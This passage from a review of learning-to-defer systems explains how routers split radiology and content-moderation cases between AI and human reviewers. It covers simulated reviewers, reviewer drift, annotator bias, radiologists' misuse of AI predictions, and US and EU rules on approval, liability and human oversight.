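Most research avoids the shortage by simulating reviewers' decisions. Sun and colleagues describe this as the current standard in the field, and did it themselves for two larger X-ray collections that had no AI-assisted readings. Researchers usually start from the ground-truth label and change it with a set probability, which may depend on the finding or the type of patient. They can then produce as many decisions as they like, and they know exactly how accurate the simulated reviewer is.

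As in Madras and colleagues' trials, the simulated reviewer's weak spots follow a category that the researchers chose, so they are easy to find. The simulated errors are also usually unrelated to the details of the image, whereas real people and AI systems often misjudge the same faint shadow. Suppose an AI and a reviewer are each right on 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of cases, and a perfect router could reach 99%. If the reviewer also gets half of the AI's errors wrong, both are wrong on 5% of cases and the limit is 95%. A simulation with independent errors would therefore put the possible gain over the AI alone at nine percentage points instead of five.

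Simulation can also err in the other direction. A simulated reviewer has no memory of the patient or knowledge of local slang, so it can't use them to correct a decision, as a real reviewer sometimes does. It also doesn't get tired or react to the cases it receives, unless someone programs it to.

### Making a few answers go further

Hemmer and colleagues tried to train a router with a method that needs the ground truth for every training case but the reviewer's answers for only a few. First, they train a network to predict the ground truth and keep its internal representation of each image. Second, they train another model on those representations to predict whether the reviewer will be right. This model also learns from images she hasn't read, using its confident predictions as provisional labels. Third, they fill in her missing answers, entering the true answer where the model predicts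 she would be right and a random wrong answer where it predicts a mistake. Any method for learning to defer can then use the completed records.

On the NIH chest X-rays, every method tested beat both the AI alone and the radiologist alone with only six of the radiologist's answers for each class. On average, the methods reached 98.96% of the accuracy they achieved with a full set of her answers. If the full set gave 90% accuracy, the shortfall would be about 0.9 percentage points, which is as much as some routers gain over the AI.

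The first step improves the model's predictions of when a reviewer will be right. With 40 answers from one simulated reviewer on a set of photographs, the predictions scored 79.7 out of 100, against 68.8 for the same technique without that step. The score combines how many of the predictions are right with how many of the reviewer's correct answers the model finds. With 5,000 answers it reached 87.0. However, the first step keeps the features of an image that help to identify the disease. If a radiologist's mistakes depend on something else, such as a particular scanner's contrast, the descriptions may omit it, and the filled-in answers will then not reflect those mistakes.

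The previous section's method for unfamiliar reviewers needs a set of past decisions from each new person. Tailor and colleagues used 140 for skin lesions and 50 for photographs and traffic signs. All the reviewers were simulated, and each was always right on one or more classes. On the other classes, they were right with a fixed probability and otherwise guessed. Ten took part in training, and the researchers replaced five of them for the test. When the reviewers' skills differed widely, the router did much better than one that assumed an average reviewer, but the advantage shrank as the reviewers became more alike.

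One version of the router kept nearly 99% of cases for the AI when a new reviewer had no past decisions. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, but it is only as safe as the AI, and a reviewer who gets no cases produces no record for the router to learn from. In screening, 140 ordinary mammograms would contain about one cancer, so a programme would have to add known cancers to the set, and radiologists may read such a set differently from a normal day's work.

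### Learning while staff change

Another approach is to keep training the router after it goes into use. How well this works depends on the feedback the system gets after each decision. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers a setting where the true outcome always arrives but the reviewer's answer is known only if the system pays for it. The system can then score the AI on every case, but the reviewer only on the cases she received.

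*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the system learns whether the decision maker it chose was right, and it allows the set of available reviewers to change from one case to the next. The system makes some choices at random to avoid settling too early on one decision maker, and it gives extra weight to the results of unlikely choices. If a reviewer had a 2.5% chance of getting a case, her result counts 40 times, to make up for the similar cases she didn't get.

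Under fairly strong assumptions about how well a simple linear model fits the problem, the total excess loss over the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The bound on the average excess loss per case therefore shrinks as T grows, but halving it takes eight times as many cases. Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts who each knew two categories and guessed on the others. Even in the hardest version, when the experts' knowledge and availability both changed over time, the system mostly consulted experts on categories they knew.

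The random choices would be hard to justify in a clinic. The schedule behind the T^(2/3) result makes about 10% of choices at random by the thousandth case, and it chooses among the AI's possible answers as well as the reviewers. With two possible answers and two radiologists, half of those random choices would be diagnoses. A hospital could randomise only which radiologist reads a scan, but it would then learn nothing about the AI's answers on the scans it hands over. The method also doesn't solve the problem of missing biopsies, because it requires knowing whether an all-clear was right.

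### Reviewers whose skill drifts

A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A router that uses one accuracy figure for the whole day would send reviewers too few cases early and too many later.

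Mou and colleagues let the reviewer's side of the best rule depend on time and leave the AI's side unchanged. One version of their router has a separate "defer" output for each position in a working session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries forward information from earlier cases, including whether the reviewer was right on the last case she received. In training, the network receives this result for every case. In use, it receives the result only for cases it hands over, and otherwise keeps the last one it received.

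Mou and colleagues built simulated reviewers from the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled photographs. The recurrent router raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, compared with a router that ignored time, for the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, and by 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points for the other two. They then replayed the three people's real answers, one of the few direct checks on a simulation. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated ones, though with only 200 answers per person the smallest could be chance. The result is encouraging, but the photographs showed everyday objects such as cats and lorries, and people may not make the same pattern of mistakes when diagnosing disease.

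Most of the gain came from learning when each person tends to tire. The system lost at most 0.36 points when it received no feedback on the reviewer's answers. Feedback was more useful when the reviewer's accuracy dropped at times when it hadn't dropped in training.

The evidence from medicine and moderation is weaker. For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the shape of the drift from a fatigue study of trainee radiologists, then exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The improvement from 0.792 to 0.836, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, therefore shows that the method can follow drift of that size, but it shows little about how much a hospital would gain. For hate speech, they invented the accuracy curves and used sessions of ten tweets. In every simulation, the reviewer's accuracy depended only on the time, although tiredness probably reduces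 accuracy more on difficult cases.

A router that responds to drift in reviewers' accuracy may stop sending posts to a moderator who makes several mistakes before lunch, and then it can't detect when her accuracy recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use the records of each person's accuracy over time to monitor staff, and recommend using them only for handover decisions. Reviewers who expect such monitoring have a reason to oppose collecting the data.

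### When annotators disagree

All these methods estimate the reviewer's accuracy, so they need correct answers to compare hers with. In moderation, there may be no answer that everybody accepts. A widely used hate-speech dataset has 24,783 English tweets in three classes: hate speech, offensive language that isn't hate speech, and neither. Three people labelled each tweet, and the majority answer became the ground truth (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026, *Too Much of the Same*). Mou and colleagues cite research that found people's judgements of abusive language also shift between labelling sessions.

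Scoring reviewers against a majority vote that includes their own label overstates their accuracy. Suppose three people label posts as allowed or prohibited, and one of them tosses a coin. The other two agree on 70% of posts, and she matches them half the time. On the remaining 30%, her vote decides the majority, so she always counts as right. Her measured accuracy is therefore 65%, rather than the 50% expected from chance. All of the inflation comes from the contested posts, which a platform is most likely to send for review. Researchers can avoid it by leaving the reviewer's own vote out of the ground truth.

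Suppose 60% of trained moderators would prohibit a certain kind of post and 40% would allow it, and the ground truth is the answer of one moderator picked at random. An AI that always answers "prohibited" is right 60% of the time, while a second moderator from the same group agrees with the first only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Unless moderators have information that the AI lacks, the best deferral rule is to leave these posts to the AI. Using the majority vote of many moderators as the ground truth would favour the AI even more.

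This is the opposite of normal practice, in which people judge the ambiguous posts. Platforms can avoid the paradox by having a policy expert rule on each post and scoring both the AI and the moderators against those rulings. Every post then has a correct answer, but only because the platform has chosen to treat the expert's ruling as correct. Expert rulings also cost more than votes.

### How a router passes on bias

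If the people who supply the ground truth share a bias, training will count that bias as accuracy. For example, if 10 of 100 posts in a dialect break the rules, two annotators who don't know the dialect might both prohibit those 10 and the same 30 harmless posts, while a third, who speaks it, prohibits only the 10. A majority vote would label 40 posts as violations, so the first two annotators would score 100% and the third 70%. An AI trained on these labels will copy the first two, and the router will learn not to consult the third, even though only the third judged every post correctly.

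Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the hate-speech dataset has known annotation biases that a handover system may inherit, but they did not measure the effect. Hemmer and colleagues cite evidence that a model can amplify existing biases by abstaining on uncertain cases.

Some methods try to correct for this. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unfairness to the training loss, and Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi balanced error rates across protected groups. Many newer methods have no such correction, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states that its own method has none. The corrections also depend on the ground truth. In the dialect example, a rule that equalised error rates would treat the 30 wrongful removals as correct, so the measured error rates could be equal while speakers of the dialect still wrongly lost their posts.

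A router can also distort the mix of cases that a reviewer sees. Pesenti and colleagues tested three handover methods on the task of detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they handed over between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, that class would make up between 12% and 16% of the reviewer's cases, about four or five times its normal share. Sending the reviewer more of the cases that are hard for the AI may be sensible, but her accuracy was measured on a different mix.

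That matters if reviewers' accuracy depends on the mix of cases they see. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified the smooth ones correctly 72% of the time when half of their pictures were smooth, and 62% of the time when nine in ten were. They were not experts and got no feedback, so the drop may not be the same size for radiologists, who expect an uneven mix. But if a similar effect exists in clinics, a reviewer's past record would be a poor guide to her accuracy as soon as the router began choosing her cases. Decisions collected after launch would reflect the new mix, but retraining the router on them would change the mix again.

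## What reviewers do with the cases and predictions they are given

When a router goes into use, the mix of cases a reviewer gets can change, and she may also see the AI's output next to each case. If seeing the output affects how often she is right, the router's estimate of her accuracy is out of date.

### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the experiment that produced the Collab-CXR dataset. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI received. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and decided whether to recommend treatment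 or follow-up.

Radiologists differ widely in skill, so the researchers compared each one's performance across conditions. Most (159) read a different set of cases under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it.

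Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the ground truth was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling positive cases from negative ones, but showing them its predictions did not significantly improve their average performance. The predictions did influence them, shrinking the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history brought their probabilities 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdicts. Some of that gain may arise only because the specialists had read the same history, but it is also what one would expect if reviewers can use information that the AI lacks.

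The average was flat because the AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when they gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when they gave it a probability in the middle of the range. Seeing a prediction would never make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average, because she could ignore it whenever it didn't help. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly.

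### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined their own evidence with the AI's and found two errors. The first, which the researchers call automation neglect, is that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. (The opposite error is automation bias.) On a scale where a perfect reasoner gives both sources a weight of 1, the radiologists gave their own evidence 0.88 and the AI's 0.26.

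Their second error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in five has a certain finding, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. This multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, so her probability is 50%.

Now she sees the AI's prediction. Suppose for simplicity that the AI is calibrated and has used everything she saw in the image, and that she knows nothing else about the patient. She should then adopt whatever probability the AI gives. If that is 50%, the AI has probably detected the same shadow, and she should stay at 50%. But if she treats the prediction as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%.

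| AI's probability, which is also the right answer | Her answer if she treats it as new evidence | Her answer with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 59% |
| 33% | 67% | 54% |
| 2% | 8% | 34% |

The last column uses weights of 0.88 and 0.26. In the first row, giving the AI too little weight limits the error from counting the shadow twice. In the second row, she adjusts her estimate in the wrong direction. She takes the AI's prediction of 33% as a further sign of disease because it is above the usual rate of 20%. But it is below her own estimate of 50%, which means the AI found something in the image that counts against the shadow. In the third row, she adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

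The radiologists made the same mistake as in the second row. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own probabilities on average, but a perfect reasoner would have lowered theirs. The researchers estimate that treating the AI as independent would move a radiologist's probability in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. AI assistance made the radiologists less accurate in those readings.

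This explanation fitted the data better than the two alternatives the researchers tested, but they had not registered that analysis in advance. The evidence for the loss of accuracy when the AI was uncertain is stronger, because it comes directly from comparing readings with and without the AI.

### The AI or the person, but rarely both

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient, with or without AI, and that the AI is free. They found that an AI-assisted radiologist is rarely the best choice. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, an AI-assisted radiologist does better than an unassisted one, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist is more accurate than the AI, and she does best without seeing its prediction.

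For cloudy patches in the lungs, the best policy sends up to 51% of cases to a radiologist, who decides most of them without AI. This policy reduces the cost of errors and saves $4.90 per case compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases.

The result depends on the radiologists' reasoning errors. If they combined the evidence perfectly and a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI should decide only 21% of cases alone, and AI-assisted radiologists should decide the rest. The case against assistance would weaken if training could correct these errors, but the experiment did not test whether it could.

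The estimated savings are also probably too high for a hospital, because the calculation covers one finding at a time. A radiologist who has to check an X-ray for a broken rib will open it even if the AI has already ruled out a cloudy patch.

### A handover rule that needs no theory of the reviewer

A designer doesn't need to know why people misuse predictions in order to decide which cases to give them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper revised in August 2026, measure only the result. They define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the AI's calibrated probability x. If the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The system should therefore hand a case over when

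V(x) ≥ max(x, 1 − x).

They estimated V by asking 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. The participants could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, a language model that had no internet access in this experiment, supplied the probabilities.

When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the AI would have been right 50%, so those statements should go to people. At 0.81, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done better by accepting the AI's answer, which is right 81% of the time. The AI should decide when its probability is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people should decide the rest.

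This is the same comparison as in Mozannar and Sontag's rule, except that it uses the person's accuracy when she can see the AI's prediction. V therefore already includes the effects of misplaced trust, double counting and reduced effort. But a rule based on V, like a confidence threshold, treats two statements with the same score alike unless the designer estimates a separate V for each subject.

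The method also assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on which cases were given that probability. Suppose the AI reports 0.5 for every statement in a group. It might be unsure about each one, or it might be certain that half are true and half are false but report only the average. If the statements the AI is certain about are also easier for people, people will be more accurate in the second situation, even though they see the same probability.

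The researchers tested the assumption by using V to predict how well several policies would work, then trying the policies on about 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | The overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three AI probabilities (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 72.5% |
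| People decide everything | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest | The share of true statements among the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for them.

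The best policy combines handover with assistance, but the assistance raises accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. It also increases human time from about 16 to 20 seconds per statement (averaged over all statements, including those the AI decides), mainly because the best policy with assistance hands over more cases. If people have to make every decision, seeing the AI's probability raises accuracy by 3.5 points.

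Uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate in one experiment, but the fact-checking experiment gave no sign that hiding such predictions would help. One likely reason is that people and the AI shared less evidence in fact-checking. The radiologists and their AI looked at the same image, whereas the fact-checking participants could search the web and their AI relied on what it had learned in training. The participants' judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's once the true answer was taken into account, so there was little shared evidence to count twice.

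### Less effort and too much confidence

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 0.5 probability of being true, and they used outside sources less often. This reduced accuracy slightly, mostly on statements the AI was confident were false. Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about avoids most of the problem, because people make less effort on those cases.

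The participants' overconfidence was a larger problem than their neglect of the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, the main weighting error was trusting the AI too little.

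The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to it. Two experiments with different tasks can't establish this. If they are right, radiologists would benefit most from learning when to trust the AI, and amateur fact-checkers would benefit most from seeing how often they themselves are wrong.

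The researchers also used V to estimate results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without running another experiment. With web access, the model was right on 86.4% of statements. The best rule would hand over 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would reach 86.7% accuracy. If people decided every case with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

The estimate may overstate even this small role for people. It assumes that V stays the same, but a model with web access can read the same pages as the participants, so people would have less to add. The ground truth is also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 of the model's supposed errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

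### Five years of AI flags in one hospital system

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how people change after years of working with the same AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied scans for pulmonary embolism at an American hospital system that introduced AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. Their data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, including years before the AI arrived, with 62,915 scans and 187 radiologists in the period with AI.

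The radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off.

The radiologists may have learned which flags to trust, for example by finding out what happened to earlier patients. Or they may have begun to check flags less carefully before accepting them, which would be automation bias. The rejection rate isn't enough to tell which happened. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, of which 85 show a real clot and 15 are false alarms.

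| | Flags rejected | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected | Mistakes by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Later, after learning | 12 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Later, with growing deference | 12 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

If the radiologists are learning, they stop rejecting real clots but still catch most of the false alarms. If they are deferring to the AI, they miss fewer clots but accept nine false alarms, so they make as many mistakes as before and are no better at telling the two apart. To know which had happened, a hospital would need an independent ground truth for the flagged scans, which the study doesn't have.

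Follow-up scans provide little evidence. When a radiologist had rejected a flag and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65.4% of cases and that there was one in 30.8%. These percentages imply only about 26 patients. A clot could also have formed or dissolved between the two scans, and patients who return for a second scan are not typical.

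The fall in rejections may also have other causes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that radiologists may agree with the AI to reduce their legal risk if a clot is missed. The software's interface improved during the study, and some sites joined later than others. Radiologists appear in the data for an average of only 1.7 years, so the fall may also partly reflect staff turnover rather than individual radiologists changing their minds.

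The overall rate of diagnosis does not settle the question either. The AI flagged 10.66% of scans, so accepting an extra 18% of flags should raise the share of scans diagnosed with a clot by about 1.9 percentage points, if nothing else changed. The researchers saw no clear change, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, so they could easily have missed a rise of that size.

Five years after the AI was introduced, some radiologists still rejected about half of its flags, while the median radiologist rejected none. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month and would have seen about seven flags a year.

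Whatever the cause, a router trained on the first year's decisions would have been wrong about the reviewers by the third year. They could have added more than it predicted if they had learned, or would have caught fewer of the AI's false alarms than predicted if they had become more deferential.

### Who reads first

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's output can't be influenced by it or use it as a reason to look less carefully, but she has to do a full reading before the AI can help.

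In the fact-checking experiment, people saw the AI's probability first and made less effort when the AI was confident. In PRAIM, radiologists decided before they saw the safety net's alerts. They changed their minds after nearly half of the alerts, so deciding first did not make them unwilling to reconsider.

Reviewers may not use a system in the order its designers intended. The embolism software was designed to move flagged scans to the top of the queue, but for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. The AI therefore served mostly as a check during the reading and did little to change which scans she read first.

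In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read every case without AI and then again with it. In the other parts, the AI's prediction could be on the screen at the first reading. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the conditions affected the quality of diagnosis, though radiologists became faster as they got used to the software. However, different people took part in each design, so the experiment did not directly test which order is better.

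Having radiologists read the scan before they see the AI's prediction would not prevent double counting either. A radiologist who has already written down a 50% chance of disease can still treat the AI's 50% as a second, independent sign of disease. The UK's EDITH trial will compare having a person read first with having the AI read first, but the two arrangements also differ in how many people read each scan.

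### A queue with more positives

A router that sends a reviewer more positive cases can change her answers even if her skill at reading images has not changed. The median radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment acted as if a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding. Under that weighting, she should recommend follow-up whenever the probability of disease is above one third.

Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it. In an ordinary queue, where 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with the shadow has a 31% chance of being ill, so the radiologist does not recommend follow-up. In a queue where half the patients are ill, a patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of being ill, so she does recommend it. Her sensitivity rises from zero to 80%, and her specificity falls from 100% to 80%. Real scans contain more than one clue,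 so the change would be less abrupt, but sensitivity and specificity measured in the first queue would still poorly predict those in the second.

People also adjust when nobody tells them the mix has changed, as participants in Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment did. Telling them the new share of positives at least allows them to adjust correctly. In the fact-checking experiment, 65% of all statements were true, but only 57% of those the AI left to people. Participants who did not see the AI's individual predictions were told the 57% figure.

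The best cut-offs depend on what reviewers know about the AI's prediction. If they see its exact probability, the AI should decide the cases below 0.33. If they know only the average for their queue, the lower cut-off rises to 0.39. A reviewer who knows only the average would treat a statement that the AI rates at 0.35 as 57% likely to be true before checking it, and would be wrong more often, so the AI should decide that case itself. A designer who trains a router before deciding what to show reviewers may end up with the wrong cut-offs.

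A router also changes how difficult the reviewers' cases are. People working without AI were right on 68.9% of all statements, but on only about 64% of those the AI rated between 0.40 and 0.68. Their overall record would therefore overstate their accuracy on the cases a handover rule is most likely to send them. A router can allow for this if it estimates reviewers' accuracy for each kind of case.

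It is harder to allow for the effect of seeing the AI's output. People's unaided record predicted that they would be right on 61% of the statements that the AI rated below 0.40 and 74% of those it rated above 0.68. When they saw an average AI probability for each group, they were right on 73% and 78%. For the statements in between, the unaided record and V both predicted 64%. In this experiment, the unaided record was a good guide where the AI was uncertain, but it underestimated how well people would do with the AI's help where the AI was confident.

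## Legal duties, approval and cost

A hospital that wants to train a router must first check what its software may legally do. Regulators approve a diagnostic program for a stated use, which usually includes a person reading the scan. Online platforms have more freedom in how they make the first decision on a post, but European law requires them to involve staff when a user complains.

### What American regulators approve

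The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies radiology software by how it helps the person reading the images. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes four classes that are relevant to handover.

| Class | What the software does | What the clinician still does | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Reads every scan as usual | Effective triage, such as a shorter wait for review |
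| Detection aid | Marks suspicious areas | Reviews the scan and makes the diagnosis | Readers do better with it |
| Diagnosis aid for suspected cancer | Describes how suspicious a lesion looks | Makes the diagnosis | Readers do better with it; results for the software alone |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Finds and describes fractures, lesions and other findings | Reviews the whole scan | As above, with test readers who match the intended users |

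None of these classes allows the software to decide a case alone. Triage software can bring a scan to a doctor's attention sooner, but it "does not remove cases from a reading queue". A router that left some scans to the AI alone would break that condition. Even MASAI's arrangement, in which one program set the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, fits none of the four classes, because triage software may not mark locations on the image and a detection aid may not triage.

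The FDA can add new device classes, as it did for triage software in February 2018 when it granted a request to classify one new device (FDA, 2020). The FDA product database shows that later triage products go through a simpler procedure called 510(k), in which the maker argues that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. The first maker of a program that clears chest X-rays by itself would have no such device to cite. That gives companies a reason to sell aids instead, although this is an inference from the rules, not a motive any company has stated.

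The evidence required for approval also has little to do with handover. Detection and diagnosis aids must improve readers' average performance, and no test covers dividing the scans between a reader and a program. The chest X-ray AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not significantly help its readers, so it would fall short as an aid, even though the researchers calculated that it should decide many of the cases alone.

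### When retraining changes the device

A router needs retraining as readers and software change. In the United States, a maker generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a router so that it leaves different patients to the AI would probably count as such a change.

A maker can ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. In June 2026 the agency included such plans in its rules for quantitative imaging software, which takes measurements from scans. Under the eCFR, the maker must document the planned changes and how it will test them, assess their risks, and give users a version history. Makers of other devices have been able to submit such plans since the law changed in 2022. A plan for a router might specify retraining it every quarter on the past year's readings and releasing the new version only if sensitivity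 on a fixed set of scans stays above a set level. But the maker would be promising in advance that the method works for readers at hospitals it has never studied.

EU law gives makers of high-risk AI systems a reason not to change their designs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, explains that if a system is already on the market at a cut-off date, its maker can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties as long as its design stays the same. A significant design change ends the exemption. Article 43 of the Act makes an exception for changes that the maker planned and documented at its first assessment, but a system sold before the cut-off may never have had that assessment.

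The medical device rules may loosen. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed allowing some updates without a full reassessment. The reform would also give hospitals some flexibility over devices they develop themselves, which could include a system for routing cases between AI and clinicians. This is a negotiating position and not yet law.

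### Liability for a scan nobody read

When a radiologist misses a cancer, a court can ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If nobody looked at the scan, the patient has no individual reading to challenge, so she has to claim that the hospital was careless in adopting the handover rule or that the software was defective. It is unsettled how courts would divide responsibility between the hospital and the software maker, and MASAI's researchers gave this as one reason for leaving recall decisions with radiologists.

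The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a patient must prove that a defect in the software caused her harm, but not that the maker was careless. A missed cancer does not by itself prove a defect, because if the maker truthfully states a sensitivity of 90%, users should expect the software to miss one cancer in ten. She would need other evidence, such as much worse performance on her type of scanner, although courts can presume a defect in some cases that are too technical for her to prove.

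A hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can itself count as the manufacturer. Attaching a locally trained router might be such a modification, depending on the product and its approved use, so a cautious hospital lawyer might well advise against it.

### What is left to choose when a person reads every scan

If the AI can't decide alone, a programme can still choose how many people read a scan, in what order they and the AI read it, and what AI output they see. For each scan, the best rule then chooses among these arrangements instead of among decision makers, picking the one with the lowest expected cost of errors plus reading time.

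For the number of readers, the main quantity is the chance that a second reader finds a cancer that the first one missed:

P(cancer) × P(first reader misses it) × P(second reader finds it, given that the first missed it)

With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Kind of scan | Chance of cancer | First reader misses | Second finds what the first missed | Extra cancers per 1,000 second readings |
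|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI score | 0.02% | 30% | 50% | 0.03 |
| High AI score, obvious mass | 7% | 2% | 50% | 0.7 |
| High AI score, faint distortion | 7% | 40% | 50% | 14 |

A risk threshold sends high-scoring scans to a second reader whether they show faint distortions or obvious masses. A rule trained on past double readings could prioritise the faint distortions, where a second reading finds twenty times as many cancers as it does for obvious masses. Using this rule would not require permission for the AI to make any decisions.

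The AI can read a scan first and set the number of human readers, or it can check scans after a person has cleared them. Chae describes a French study by Tourasse and colleagues that took the second approach, using AI to recheck mammograms classified as normal or benign. Radiologists then have extra work only where the AI disagrees with that classification.

The programme can also hide the AI's output on scans where it would mislead the reader, which Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest happens when the AI's predictions are uncertain. However, US regulations require the labels of detection and diagnosis aids to describe the intended reading protocol. A hospital that showed the marks on some scans and hid them on others might depart from the use the regulator cleared.

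PRAIM's figures for scans tagged normal give a rough idea of how much reading time a duty to read every scan adds. For 100,000 women with two readers each, the tagged scans would take about 500 hours to read and yield about seven cancers. A programme might reasonably decide that finding seven cancers justifies 500 hours of reading, but it should also consider how many cancers readers would find if they spent those hours on harder scans.

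### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. Neither article requires a person to review every case, so the Act does not by itself rule out letting the AI decide some cases alone.

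Diagnostic AI is generally high-risk in the European Union because device law requires an outside body to assess it. The EU postponed the high-risk duties for such products to 2 August 2028, and those for uses listed separately in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. It said it did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Annex III does not name content moderation, so a classifier that removes posts is not usually high-risk. A trained router might be, because the annex covers systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A router that assigns posts to moderators according to their past error rates arguably does both, but a confidence threshold does neither. If regulators read the annex this way, a platform or hospital that replaced a threshold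 with a router that assigns cases to individual reviewers on this basis would take on high-risk duties from December 2027.

The duties for medical devices could still change before they apply. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard explains in *AI in Medicine* that a Commission proposal of December 2025 would exempt devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, while letting the Commission add specific rules later. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the Council, which represents national governments, prevailed on the July amendment, and both sets of rules stayed in force. The industry group then focused on the revision of device law. In December, the Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate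 AI requirements, but wanted hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

The July amendment requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where equivalent device rules can replace parts of the Act. This applies to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the maker's duty to design for oversight (Article 14) but not the hospital's duty to assign competent people (Article 26).

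### Complaints and error rates on platforms

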